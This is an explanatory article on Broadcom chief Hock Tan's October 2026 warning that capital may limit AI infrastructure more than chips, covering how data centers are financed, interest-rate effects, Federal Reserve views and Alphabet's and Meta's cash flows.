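# Hock Tan's October 2026 warning that capital could limit AI infrastructure more than chips

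## What was said in Singapore, and how AI data centers are paid for

On 12 October 2026 Hock Tan, the chief executive of the American chip company Broadcom, told a conference in Singapore that capital "might be the biggest constraint" on artificial intelligence, ahead of shortages of semiconductors, memory chips and electricity. Capital here means money invested for years in the hope of a profit. Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of Intel, said on the same panel that the challenge ahead was capital and its cost.

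AI systems run in data centers, buildings full of specialised computers with heavy power and cooling equipment. Building one requires chips, memory, electricity, land and money at the same time, and a shortage of any one of them can hold up the rest. The binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output now, so adding more of the others would not help. For example, more chips are of no use to a finished data center that has no power connection. Hock Tan's remark amounts to a forecast that money will become the binding constraint. The remark circulated in several slightly different versions.

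### The panel of 12 October

The Singapore bank DBS hosted the event, its first Asia Future Forward Conference. DBS (2026) expected some 700 business leaders, entrepreneurs and investors to attend. In an interview, *Discussing the future of AI in Singapore and Asia* (Lee, 2026), the bank's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, described the conference as a platform for exploring the next phase of AI growth. The bank also hopes to become known as a neutral go-between connecting capital with AI projects across Asia.

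The banker Tan Su Shan moderated the panel. Its subject was where the next trillion dollars of AI investment will come from, according to Tan and Tan (2026) in *'Wasting money, spending tokens'*, a report for Singapore's Business Times. (Both speakers, the moderator and the two reporters all have the surname Tan.) She had asked about money, so neither executive raised it unprompted. 李 reports in *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒，AI发展最大制约因素是资本*, an account for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that she also said the market is reassessing the risk of AI financing.

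In his answer, Hock Tan compared the AI boom to the gold rushes, in which the people who sold picks and shovels did well whether or not anyone struck gold. He argued that the boom has so far favored hardware sellers and will not last if they remain the only winners. Frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that develop the most capable AI models, could sustain it through the value they create. Tan did not doubt near-term demand for computing, but he had doubts about whether the labs' customers are getting their money's worth yet.

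Accounts differ on what Hock Tan said about capital. In a short Reuters dispatch on the website of KSL, a Utah broadcaster, *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*, he says capital "will be" the biggest constraint facing "the company", meaning Broadcom. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘They are in a casino’* for Fortune, relays CNBC's version, in which capital "might be the biggest constraint" on the AI industry. Deutscher (2026), in *Intel, Broadcom CEOs flag AI industry challenges at financial event*, quotes the same words and also applies them to the sector. A Chinese-language account on Wallstreetcn, 龙's *英特尔和博通CEO同日警告*, omits the hedge and reports him as saying that the biggest constraint "is" capital.

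"Might be" is the best-supported version of Tan's verb because it comes from CNBC, which quoted him in English, while Reuters paraphrased him and 龙 translated his words. MarketWatch asked Broadcom and DBS for a recording or transcript of the panel, but published *Was Broadcom CEO bullish or bearish on AI?* (2026) without either.

It is less clear what capital constrains, because the quoted fragment does not include it. Reporters supplied both "the company" and "the AI industry". The industry reading fits the occasion better. The panel was about investment in AI at large, and a shortage of electricity, which Hock Tan compared with capital, affects data center owners far more directly than chip designers. Even the Reuters headline mentions "AI-fuelled tech growth" rather than Broadcom. The narrower reading is still possible, because Broadcom itself has had trouble getting memory and wafers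 (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips), and Reuters reports Hock Tan as saying that the company is overcoming those shortages. The two readings differ little in practice, since a customer who cannot raise money cannot buy Broadcom's chips.

Lip-Bu Tan's words are easier to establish. Deutscher quotes him as saying that if the industry has any challenge "in the front", it is "capital and the cost of capital". He added that over a longer period people will want to see a return on investment. 郑 (2026), in *博通、英特尔CEO警告资金成为AI扩张瓶颈，美股多只半导体股下跌*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, also credits the point about rising costs to him, as the head of Intel.

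Several reports add that higher interest rates and bond yields make data centers and chips more expensive to finance. This appears to be the journalists' own background rather than Hock Tan's reasoning, since none of the reports quotes him on interest rates. *Vd:ar pekar ut en möjlig flaskhals i AI-boomen* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish report, makes the point without attributing it to anyone. Hock Tan can safely be credited only with a claim about whether there will be enough capital, while Lip-Bu Tan made the claim about its cost.

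Both men also said that buyers want more computing hardware than the industry can supply. If they were right, hardware was still the tighter limit in October 2026, at least for customers who already had the money. Hock Tan expected the physical shortages to ease over the following years, and his remark makes most sense as a guess about what will limit AI infrastructure once they do.

### What Broadcom and Intel sell

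Broadcom's AI business relies largely on custom AI chips, each designed for a single customer. 郑 names Google and OpenAI among the companies it develops them with. Broadcom also supplies the network processors that carry data between the machines in a data center, so it can profit from a new site even when the main AI chips there come from another company. Osmonbekov puts Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors at about $68 billion since late 2023. Of that, $16.7 billion came in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

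Intel's best-known product is the central processing unit, the general-purpose chip that runs ordinary software. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, have raised demand for these chips because agents need them to run their tools. Deutscher reports that Intel disclosed in September that it had the capacity to meet only half of its orders. For now, if Intel's customers had more money to spend, they would mostly add to its backlog. Lip-Bu Tan still called capital a challenge "in the front", which again suggests that he was looking some way ahead.

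Both companies earn more when more data centers are built, which affects how much weight their chiefs' statements deserve. A supplier who cannot fill his orders might find it convenient to say that the real problem is money. But a seller would not obviously volunteer a warning that customers may run out of funds, because it invites investors to doubt future orders. According to 龙, Broadcom was then seeking more than $50 billion from investment firms to pay for OpenAI's chips, which gave Hock Tan a close view of how willing lenders were and a reason to encourage them to lend.

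### The casino remark

Most of the attention went instead to Hock Tan's comments about investors. "A lot of investors have no clue what they are investing in", he said, according to Bloomberg's report, which Osmonbekov quotes. He added that they set very extreme expectations and then find "it's almost like they are in a casino". Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, replied "No crying in the casino" on his social network X.

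The meaning of the remark is disputed. MarketWatch points to a different version in the Hong Kong Economic Journal, in which the gamblers are investors who sell on short-term data, such as the figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue that had moved share prices the week before. (Annualized revenue is current sales projected over a full year, rather than revenue collected over twelve months.) In that version, Hock Tan was scolding people for selling AI shares too readily, nearly the opposite of what most headlines conveyed. Rich Privorotsky, a trader at Goldman Sachs, said that others had taken the comments "wildly out of context", since both executives had reaffirmed strong demand. It is hard to tell which version is right without a transcript. In either version, the remark is about how investors behave, and it is weak evidence of whether builders can raise money.

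Chip shares fell that day. Broadcom lost 1.9%, Intel lost 3.2%, and the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks the share prices of large chip companies, lost 2.7%, according to 박 (2026), in *브로드컴 CEO "AI 성장 걸림돌은 반도체 아닌 자본*, a report for the South Korean outlet iNews24. 박 attributes the fall to both worry about AI investment and ordinary profit-taking. The timing does not show that Hock Tan's warning caused it, and the individual share prices do not clearly suggest that either. Broadcom fell by less than the index, while makers of memory and storage did much worse. SanDisk was down by almost 6% in the prices that 郑 lists, and Lip-Bu Tan had said on the panel that growth in memory might slow before growth in other chips.

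### Where the money for a data center comes from

As 박 notes, building and running a data center takes very large sums for the building and power equipment, in addition to the chips. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure. The builder pays for nearly everything before the first customer pays for anything, then waits years to earn the money back. Somebody has to finance that gap, and the ways of doing so differ in who takes the risk and what they charge for it. This section compares them using an imaginary data center that costs $10 billion, with figures made up for illustration.

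A company can pay from the cash that its existing business brings in. Suppose that business brings in $30 billion a year, and the company already spends $22 billion of it on long-lived assets (its capital expenditure). The remaining $8 billion is its free cash flow. If the company also builds the $10 billion data center that year, its free cash flow drops to minus $2 billion, and it must draw on its savings or raise money from outsiders. This route suits the large cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which build the most data centers and have substantial older businesses to draw on. It does not suit OpenAI, which Hock Tan says is still losing money because of what it spends on training its models.

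Outside money comes as debt or equity. A lender has a fixed claim to interest and repayment by agreed dates. A shareholder gets part of whatever remains after lenders are paid, which may be a lot or nothing.

Large, well-known companies often borrow by selling bonds. A bond is a loan split into many small pieces, so that thousands of investors can each hold some of it. The company pays interest at fixed intervals and repays the full sum on a set date. Investors can resell their bonds before then, and the resale price affects what the company's next loan will cost. Suppose a bond will pay $105 in a year, which is the $100 originally lent plus $5 of interest. A buyer who pays $100 for it earns 5%. If nervous investors will pay only $98, the new buyer earns $7 on $98, or about 7.1%. That return is the yield. The company still owes the same $105, but to borrow again it will have to offer about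 7.1%, because investors can get that much by buying its old bonds.

A borrower negotiates a bank loan with one bank, or with a group of banks that share the loan if it is too large for one. The interest rate often moves with market rates, so the loan can become more expensive after the borrower signs. Banks also attach conditions, commonly on debt service coverage, which is the yearly cash available to pay a loan divided by the yearly payments due on it. If the imaginary data center has $1.3 billion a year left after running costs and owes its bank $1 billion a year in interest and repayments, its coverage is 1.3. Lenders generally want a figure comfortably above 1, because at exactly 1, one tenant paying late can cause a missed loan payment.

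Private credit means loans made by investment firms such as Apollo and Blackstone, outside banks and public bond markets. The money comes largely from insurers, pension funds and wealthy people. These firms can tailor a loan to an unusual project and agree to it quickly, without having to persuade a wide market of bond buyers, but they usually charge more. Outsiders also learn less about the terms, so it is harder for them to judge how readily these firms are lending.

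For big projects, the borrower is often a special-purpose company, which exists only to own certain assets and borrow against them. Its founders put in a little of their own money, and the company borrows the rest of what it needs to buy the chips or the building. It then rents them to the company that will use them and passes the rent on to its lenders. If the rent stops, the lenders can take the assets, but they usually have no claim on the founders' other property, which is why founders like the arrangement. The lenders' repayment therefore depends on the tenant and on how much second-hand chips or a half-empty building would sell for.

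Such companies often take on both senior and junior debt. The borrower repays senior debt first, so junior debt carries more risk and pays more. The imaginary data center might have $6 billion of senior debt, $3 billion of junior debt and $1 billion from shareholders. If the tenant fails and the assets sell for $7 billion, the senior lenders get back all $6 billion, the junior lenders share the remaining $1 billion and lose two thirds of their money, and the shareholders lose everything. Lenders who find the risk too high may ask for credit support, which is a stronger company's promise to cover some or all of what a weaker borrower owes. They then look mainly at the stronger company's finances. The promise may never cost that company anything, or it may cost billions in a bad year.

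A company that needs computing power can also lease a data center, paying rent over several years instead of the full price up front. Leasing shifts the need for capital to the landlord, who still has to raise the $10 billion and will usually borrow much of it on the strength of the signed lease. It can also leave the two sides with different time horizons. A building lasts for decades but AI chips age within years, and a tenant may want to be free to leave before the landlord has paid off the loan.

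A company can sell new shares instead. It owes the buyers no repayment or interest, so this kind of funding strains it least in a bad year. But existing owners end up with a smaller percentage of the company. If a company with 900 million shares sells 100 million more, people who used to own all of it now own 90%. Intel raised money this way in August 2026, reportedly selling 210.5 million shares at $95 each for about $20 billion, up from the $15 billion it had first planned. A company's first sale of shares to the public is called an initial public offering. The Australian data center company Firmus withdrew one only days before the panel in Singapore.

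Suppliers sometimes help customers fund purchases of their products, which is called vendor financing. They can lend the money, provide credit support or find other investors. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced a plan of this last type in August 2026, and Broadcom's talks about money for OpenAI's chips have the same aim. Vendor financing can bring in sales that would otherwise be delayed. But if a supplier has lent money or made promises of its own and the customer fails, the supplier loses both the future orders and the money.

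Whichever of these a builder chooses, lenders and shareholders require a return on their money, and that return is the cost of capital that Lip-Bu Tan was talking about. Suppose that in the imaginary data center the senior lenders want 6% a year on their $6 billion, the junior lenders 10% on their $3 billion and the shareholders 20% on their $1 billion. These returns come to $360 million, $300 million and $200 million, a total of $860 million a year, or 8.6% of the $10 billion. Cash that a company already has is not free either, since its shareholders could have taken the money as dividends and invested it elsewhere. To provide the required returns, the data center therefore has to earn about $860 million in its first year, after paying for electricity and staff and setting aside enough toward recovering the original $10 billion.

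## How scarce or expensive money can hold back construction

The published accounts of the panel contain only pieces of Hock Tan's reasoning. Put together, they suggest an argument in four steps:

1. The scarcest input limits how much the industry can build.
2. Chips, memory and electricity are scarce now, but they will become less so as factories and power plants open.
3. The sums of money that builders need will keep growing.
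4. So money will become the scarcest input.

Broadcom's outlook, which Stenlund summarizes, fills in the second step. The company expects memory to become easier to get as new production lines open, and electricity as new power and grid projects are finished. It expects chip manufacturing capacity to become easier to get later in the decade. But it also thinks demand for AI infrastructure may exceed what the industry can supply until at least 2029. That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion, because chips would then limit output for years.

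The two forecasts are easier to reconcile if different builders face different limits. A rich company may be waiting for chips, while a young one has a place in the queue but cannot get a loan. In August, seven weeks before the panel, Yu (2026) described finance as a second bottleneck beside chips in *Broadcom's debt push signals AI compute is becoming Wall Street asset class*.

The fourth step also doesn't follow from the first three alone. Money becomes the limit only if the amount builders need grows faster than the amount investors will supply on terms builders can accept. Something else could become scarce first, such as sites where the law allows construction. *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a count of 44 places where measures restricting data centers passed in the November 2026 US elections.

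The second and third steps are also in some tension. Shortages keep prices high, so when they ease, each chip may cost less and a given data center may need less money. But shortages also stop builders from spending money they already have. Once shortages ease, a company that had to spread its construction over four years for lack of chips might do it in two, and would need the money twice as fast. Hock Tan's argument requires the effect of faster spending to be larger than the effect of lower prices. That seems plausible if demand is as strong as he says, but it isn't obvious.

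### Refused money and expensive money

"Capital is the constraint" can mean that investors won't supply money at any price the builder could accept, or that they will supply it but charge more. The two executives' remarks are consistent with either meaning.

When money becomes more expensive, builders drop the least profitable projects first. The imaginary $10 billion data center in the previous section had to earn 8.6% a year to satisfy its lenders and shareholders. If they all ask for one percentage point more, it has to earn 9.6%. A builder who expects a 9% return will now drop the project, while one who expects 15% will go ahead and keep less of the profit. How much construction stops therefore depends on how many projects have expected returns between 8.6% and 9.6%.

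A lender's refusal can stop a project that looks profitable. Lenders may turn down even a borrower who offers a high interest rate, because a higher rate doesn't increase what a data center earns. Above a certain rate, the payments exceed the cash the building can bring in, and the borrower will default even if everything goes to plan. Lenders also commonly limit how much they lend to one company or industry, and a fund that has reached its limit may not lend more even at an attractive rate.

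Scarce money and expensive money are hard to tell apart in practice. If a builder is offered a loan at 18% for a project that will earn 12%, the builder would probably call it a refusal, while the lender would call it an offer. Deal terms and outcomes still differ between the two. Deals close at higher yields when money is only expensive, but lenders who are close to refusing shrink the loan or insist on credit support, and some deals fall through.

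### What a higher interest rate does to a loan

Many loans work like a home mortgage, with the borrower paying the same amount every year until the debt is gone. The formula is:

yearly payment = P·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

P is the amount borrowed, r is the yearly interest rate written as a decimal (0.05 for 5%) and n is the number of years. The formula gives the fixed yearly payment that repays the lender in full, with interest. A dollar that arrives in one year is worth 1/(1 + r) dollars today, since the lender could have earned interest on it in the meantime, and a dollar that arrives in two years is worth 1/(1 + r)². The formula follows from setting the total value today of all n payments equal to P.

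A $100 loan at 5%, repaid in equal annual payments over five years, requires about $23.10 a year. In the first year, $5 of that is interest and the other $18.10 reduces the debt to $81.90. The second year's interest is then only about $4.10, so more of the payment goes toward the debt. This continues each year until the fifth payment clears it.

The table compares this loan with a 20-year loan. Five years is a rough guess at the useful life of AI chips, and 20 years is a plausible period for paying off a building. All loan figures in this section are illustrative.

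| Loan of $100 | Yearly payment at 5% | Yearly payment at 8% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5 years (chips) | $23.10 | $25.05 | 8% |
| Over 20 years (buildings) | $8.02 | $10.19 | 27% |

The same rise in rates affects the 20-year loan more than three times as much as the five-year loan, because interest makes up more of what the borrower pays. At 5%, the five-year borrower pays about $115 in total, including $15 in interest, while the 20-year borrower pays about $160, including $60 in interest.

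An AI data center combines the two. If the imaginary one spends $6 billion on chips and $4 billion on everything else, and borrows the full amount on these terms, its yearly payments rise from about $1.71 billion at 5% interest to $1.91 billion at 8%. Payments go up 12%, after a much larger rise in interest rates than any in 2026. A data center full of short-lived chips is less sensitive to interest rates than an ordinary office block.

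Power plants are more like the buildings, since their owners pay for them over decades. This complicates the second step of Hock Tan's argument, because the electricity shortage eases only if somebody finances new plants and power lines, and expensive money makes that harder too. A lack of affordable financing in 2026 might therefore cause a power shortage in 2029.

### How lenders cap the size of a loan

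Lenders also commonly use debt service coverage, the ratio of income to debt payments, to decide how much to lend. Suppose a set of chips will bring in $30 a year for five years after running costs, and the lender requires coverage of 1.3. The yearly payment can then be at most $30 divided by 1.3, or about $23.08. Over five years, that payment would repay a loan of about $100 at 5% interest, or about $92 at 8%.

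If the interest rate stays at 5% but a nervous lender requires coverage of 1.6, the yearly payment can be at most $18.75, and the loan shrinks to about $81. This stricter term reduces the loan by more than twice as much as three extra percentage points of interest would.

Shareholders have to cover whatever the loan doesn't. If the chips cost $120, shareholders put in $20 in the first case, $28 after the rise in rates and $39 under the stricter coverage requirement. Their contribution nearly doubles in the last case, and they are the most expensive source of money. A young company may not find any shareholders willing to invest, and then the project stops even though the interest rate on the loan hasn't changed.

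A lender can shrink the loan by about as much without changing the coverage requirement. If it decides that the chips will be worth renting for four years instead of five, the loan falls from $100 to about $82. If it counts on $25 a year from the tenant instead of $30, the loan falls to about $83. Small doubts about the tenant or about how fast chips become obsolete therefore affect chip loans more than moderate changes in interest rates do. Interest rates matter more for buildings. On a 20-year loan, an increase in the rate from 5% to 8% cuts the amount a borrower can raise by 21%, slightly more than the 19% cut from the stricter coverage requirement.

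In the same example, a borrower with $30 a year coming in can just about repay $100 over five years at 15% interest. A lender who thinks the project is risky enough to require 18% would have to lend less or refuse.

All this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether money is limiting construction. Anyone can check interest rates daily, but the debt coverage a private lender requires of a data center rarely becomes public.

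### Interest rates and credit in late 2026

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, steers the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. On 16 September 2026, its rate-setting committee voted 12 to 0 to raise the target range by a quarter of a percentage point (Federal Reserve, 2026). This was the first rise in three years (CBS News, *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023*). On 28 October the committee voted 10 to 2 to keep the range at 3.75% to 4% (Morningstar, *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026), where it remained in early December. Lichtenberg reports that in mid-November traders saw a 96% chance of another quarter-point rise at the meeting on 8 and 9 December.

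Data center builders borrow for years at a time, so the yield on 10-year US government bonds (Treasuries) is a better guide to their borrowing costs than overnight rates are. Investors regard these bonds as about the safest loan available and charge companies a higher rate. Official data in 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb* (2026) put the yield at 5.22% on 8 October, four days before the panel, up from the low 4s earlier in the year. The yield was slightly lower on 3 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026), and was 5.01% by 4 December, according to Vizer's *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (2026), so this benchmark for long-term borrowing fell slightly in the weeks after the two executives spoke.

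The yield was still 0.90 percentage points higher than a year before. Vizer finds that the whole increase came from the real yield, the part that investors earn above expected inflation. If the rise had only reflected inflation, it might have cost a builder little in the end, provided the builder could raise its own prices along with everyone else's. A higher real yield makes borrowing more expensive even after those price increases.

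If a builder's rate also rose by 0.90 points, from 5% to 5.9%, the loan formula gives a yearly payment about 2.5% higher on the five-year loan and 8% higher on the 20-year loan. Increases that large could stop a marginal project, but they seem unlikely to stop a construction boom on their own.

The spread, the extra yield that companies pay over Treasuries of similar length, shows more about how lenders judge the borrowers themselves. *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026), an account of the Fed's Financial Stability Report of 13 November, reports that spreads on corporate bonds were below their long-run medians. They had hardly changed for companies with strong (investment-grade) credit ratings and had widened slightly for weaker ones. Lenders were therefore asking for less compensation than usual for the risk of lending to companies in general.

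The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), from the September meeting, record, however, that spreads on the large cloud companies' AI debt "remained wide". The official in charge of the Fed's market operations attributed this to the large volume of new bonds and the relatively long time until repayment. Neither reason has much to do with fear of default. Bond buyers seem to have wanted extra interest for absorbing so much of one kind of debt, which is roughly what would happen in the early stages of a capital shortage.

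AI companies may also be raising borrowing costs for everyone, including themselves. Yields on Treasuries of two to ten years rose by about 0.35 percentage points in the weeks before the Federal Reserve's September meeting. According to the minutes, market commentators attributed this partly to competition for capital from heavy AI borrowing. They also cited geopolitics and uncertainty over the Treasury's bond buyback program, while Fed officials pointed to a strong economy and expectations of higher policy rates. Nobody has separated out AI's share of the increase, so the effect is plausible but its size is unknown.

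The AI buildout may also raise its own borrowing costs by adding to inflation. At the October meeting, many Fed officials observed that demand from the buildout was straining supply and raising the prices of consumer technology, and almost all of them thought more rate rises would probably be appropriate. They were more worried about energy prices, but inflation from the buildout gives the Fed another reason to raise rates.

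Fed chairman Kevin Warsh told the press on 28 October that credit had become tighter for some businesses and households since the September rise, and that investors were becoming "somewhat more discerning" about where they put their money (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). He said overall conditions were tighter than before, but he was "unwilling and unable to call them tight". He was speaking about the whole economy, and a large AI borrower with wide spreads might have disagreed. Still, his description, given sixteen days after the panel, is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of capital.

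### How much money the buildout takes

The Fed's November report contains several very large totals that are easy to mix up. The table shows what each one includes, and also draws on 财联社's *美联储重磅报告：“AI热”正推高资产估值* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Over $680 billion | New debt for AI computing, issued by October 2026 (all of 2023: $130 billion) | 樊 |
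| Over $1.1 trillion | Outstanding AI computing debt from public markets, October 2026 | 樊 |
| Over $800 billion | Debt on the balance sheets of seven technology companies, mid-2026 | EconoTimes |
| About $3 trillion | Future leases and guarantees for data centers | 财联社 |
| Close to $1 trillion | The largest US banks' exposure to technology companies, developers, utilities and others involved in AI finance | EconoTimes |

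Adding these figures would count the same money several times. Suppose a bank lends to a developer who builds a data center for a cloud company. The loan is part of the banks' $1 trillion. The cloud company's promised rent, which the developer will use to repay the loan, is part of the $3 trillion.

Companies do not have to find the $3 trillion all at once. Spread evenly, it would come to $200 billion a year over 15 years, or $600 billion a year over five. The tenants will pay the rent mostly out of their revenue, and a guarantee may never cost anything. The landlords, though, need most of their money at the start. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, adds that such commitments at seven companies have grown faster than the companies' debt, so their borrowing alone understates how much they have promised to pay.

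These totals show what companies have already borrowed or promised, not what the buildout still needs. A claim that AI faces a trillion-dollar funding gap means little unless it specifies an interest rate, because at 8% builders want less money than at 5% and investors offer more.

The share of the bond market that AI builders already use is a better measure of how close they are to its limits. 樊 reports that AI computing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade bonds that companies outside finance issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. If AI borrowers doubled their issuance and everyone else's stayed the same, their share would be about 47%. Some investors who spread their money across industries would reach their limits for a single industry well before that, and the rest would presumably want higher yields to buy the bonds those investors turned down.

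The need for outside money can also grow much faster than construction. A company whose business brings in $100 billion a year has to raise $30 billion if it spends $130 billion on data centers, and $60 billion if it spends $160 billion, so a 23% increase in spending doubles its borrowing. Something like this may be under way, since the Fed's report noted that strong cash flow had reduced the large cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until 2026, and that the pace of AI investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s telecoms boom. This is the best support for the third step of Hock Tan's argument.

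### Whether high returns would draw in the money

A new chip factory takes years to build, but an investor can sell government bonds and buy a cloud company's bonds on the same day. If AI projects promise better returns than other uses of money, investors should fund them until they have enough money. On this view, capital cannot be the main limit on construction for long. Builders fail to raise money because their projects aren't good enough, so the real limit is the number of profitable projects.

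A good deal of evidence from 2026 is consistent with the small effect on five-year loans calculated above. By October, AI builders had issued about five times as much debt as in all of 2023 and taken a much larger share of the bond market, while long-term interest rates were rising. Warsh said that business investment was probably growing at a double-digit pace in the third quarter. Lichtenberg reports that Paul Donovan, the chief economist of UBS Global Wealth Management, called AI-related demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach". Donovan thinks the Fed could offset it only by pushing other parts of the economy close to recession. If he is right, builders expect to earn so much that one or two extra percentage points of interest make little difference.

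Investors supply the money before anyone knows what the projects will earn, so funding depends on their expectations, which can change much faster than a data center can be built. According to 中财网's *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026), an account of the October minutes, almost all Fed officials raised the risk that returns on AI investment might disappoint investors, though they did not predict that this would happen. If it did, a builder halfway through construction could lose access to loans within months, with less warning than physical shortages give.

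The way AI companies borrow could make such a change more abrupt. Most of the officials noted that AI debt had grown quickly, much of it through complex and opaque arrangements, and a few noted that the risks were increasingly concentrated in a small number of companies. 樊 describes one such arrangement from the November report. Makers of AI chips often guarantee the chips' future resale value so that a smaller company can buy them with a loan secured by the chips. The large companies frequently own shares in these smaller ones too, so money circulates among the same companies.

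This works well while demand is strong. If demand fell, used chips would lose value and the guarantees would come due just as the chip maker's sales dropped. The Fed concluded that these companies may lose much more in a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. If lenders discovered this all at once, they would have reason to lend less to all similar borrowers, including sound ones.

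Investors are also less interchangeable than the argument assumes. An insurer that buys a cloud company's bonds may not want to lend to a developer with one site and one tenant. The developer might turn to private credit, which showed some signs of strain. 樊 reports that business development companies, a type of fund that lends mainly to mid-sized businesses, had fallen in price, were still limiting withdrawals and had more money leaving than coming in. These funds are only one part of private credit and don't usually finance data centers, so this is weak evidence about AI, but it does show that some lenders can run short of money while the bond market sets records.

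The opposing view holds up fairly well for large investment-grade borrowers in 2026, because they got the money, though they paid more than before. The totals are much weaker evidence about everyone else, since they count only the loans that went through. The $680 billion doesn't reflect a developer who asked for $5 billion and got nothing, or a company that saw the terms on offer and never applied. Those cases appear only in the histories of particular financings.

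## How the large cloud companies pay for their spending

The large cloud companies should be the last builders of AI infrastructure to run short of money, because they have profitable older businesses and lenders know them well. If investors were already limiting even these companies' spending in late 2026, Hock Tan's warning would apply to nearly every builder. Otherwise, he could still be right about weaker borrowers.

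Four of the five planned capital expenditure of up to $740 billion for 2026, against about $410 billion in 2025.

| Company | Plan for 2026 | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | Kept up its heavy spending after its October results |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | Confirmed in October, after an increase in July |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Expects spending to accelerate |
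| Meta | $135–145 billion | Raised the lower end from $130 billion in October |

Amazon's figure comes from a count that Fortune published in October. Alphabet had planned $180–190 billion until July, according to S&P Global (2026), and intends to spend about 60% of the new total on servers and the rest on data centers and networking equipment. Microsoft's target comes from a report by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) on the company's October bond sale. Meta's range also covers principal payments on finance leases, as EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) notes. Accountants treat such a lease as a purchase on credit. Companies don't all count the same items as capital spending, so the table is better for comparing each company with its own past than with the others.

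AI spending averages 3.6% of GDP a year, a higher share than earlier construction booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecoms reached, according to *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026).

### Cash flow at Alphabet and Meta

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash on long-lived assets (capital expenditure) than their businesses brought in before that spending (operating cash flow). The figures below are in billions of dollars and come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), and *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

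| Quarter | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Q3 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Alphabet, Q3 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta, Q3 2025 | 30.0 | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| Meta, Q3 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

Meta's business brought in more cash than a year earlier, so its free cash flow fell only because capital expenditure rose. Meta took a charge of about $9.9 billion to settle claims by US states over harm to teenagers. The charge cut its reported profit, but Meta will pay the states over a decade, so it had probably not paid most of the money by September.

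At Alphabet, higher capital expenditure accounts for about four fifths of the fall in free cash flow. The rest comes from operating cash flow, which dropped 13% even though operating profit rose 30%. Rijo traces much of that difference to the timing of payments. Customers owed Alphabet more than before, it paid a large tax bill, and it bought goods that it had not yet sold. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. Alphabet doesn't explain the increase, but it has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, which it would need to stock.

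These and similar items used $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter. Without them, operating cash flow would have been $59.7 billion, and Alphabet would have had about $8 billion left after capital expenditure. A single quarter of negative free cash flow is therefore weak evidence that Alphabet's spending has outgrown its income.

Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first nine months, so it needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. Even the lower figure is 23% more than it spent in the third quarter, and it exceeds the $59.7 billion that the business would have brought in without the timing effects.

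Alphabet's free cash flow over the twelve months to September was $19.7 billion, but that total will soon fall because all of it came from the last quarter of 2025. For the first nine months of 2026, free cash flow was about minus $4.8 billion. To bring the 2026 figure up to zero, Alphabet would need about $68 billion of operating cash in the fourth quarter, 60% more than in the third.

### What negative free cash flow means

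A company can be very profitable and have negative free cash flow. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion for its shareholders in the same quarter. Profit and free cash flow differ mainly because accountants spread the cost of buildings and equipment, such as data centers, over their useful lives and deduct a share from each period's profit as depreciation. Alphabet deducted all $51.4 billion of its capital expenditure from the quarter's free cash flow, but only $8.4 billion of depreciation from its profit.

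The rest of the cost reduces profit later, through depreciation. Suppose Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026, with 60% going to servers that last five years and 40% to assets that last 20. Depreciation on those purchases would then be $28 billion a year, including $24 billion for the servers. Alphabet's operating profit in the third quarter was $40.6 billion, or about $162 billion a year at that rate, so the company could bear this. But it plans to spend more in 2027, and each year's purchases add more depreciation. Revenue from the new data centers has to grow quickly enough to cover it.

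A company with negative free cash flow may still be able to raise money, but investors gain an influence over construction that they didn't have when Alphabet and Meta paid for everything themselves. They could limit construction by refusing to provide money when these companies ask for it.

### Alphabet: plenty of money, too little computing capacity

Alphabet raised $41.1 billion in the third quarter by selling $28.7 billion of notes (a kind of bond) and $12.4 billion of shares. That was far more than it needed to cover its negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion. It also stopped buying back its own shares, which it was still doing a year earlier.

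In June, Alphabet announced an $84.8 billion equity sale, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Alphabet increased the size of the offering, which suggests it had no shortage of buyers.

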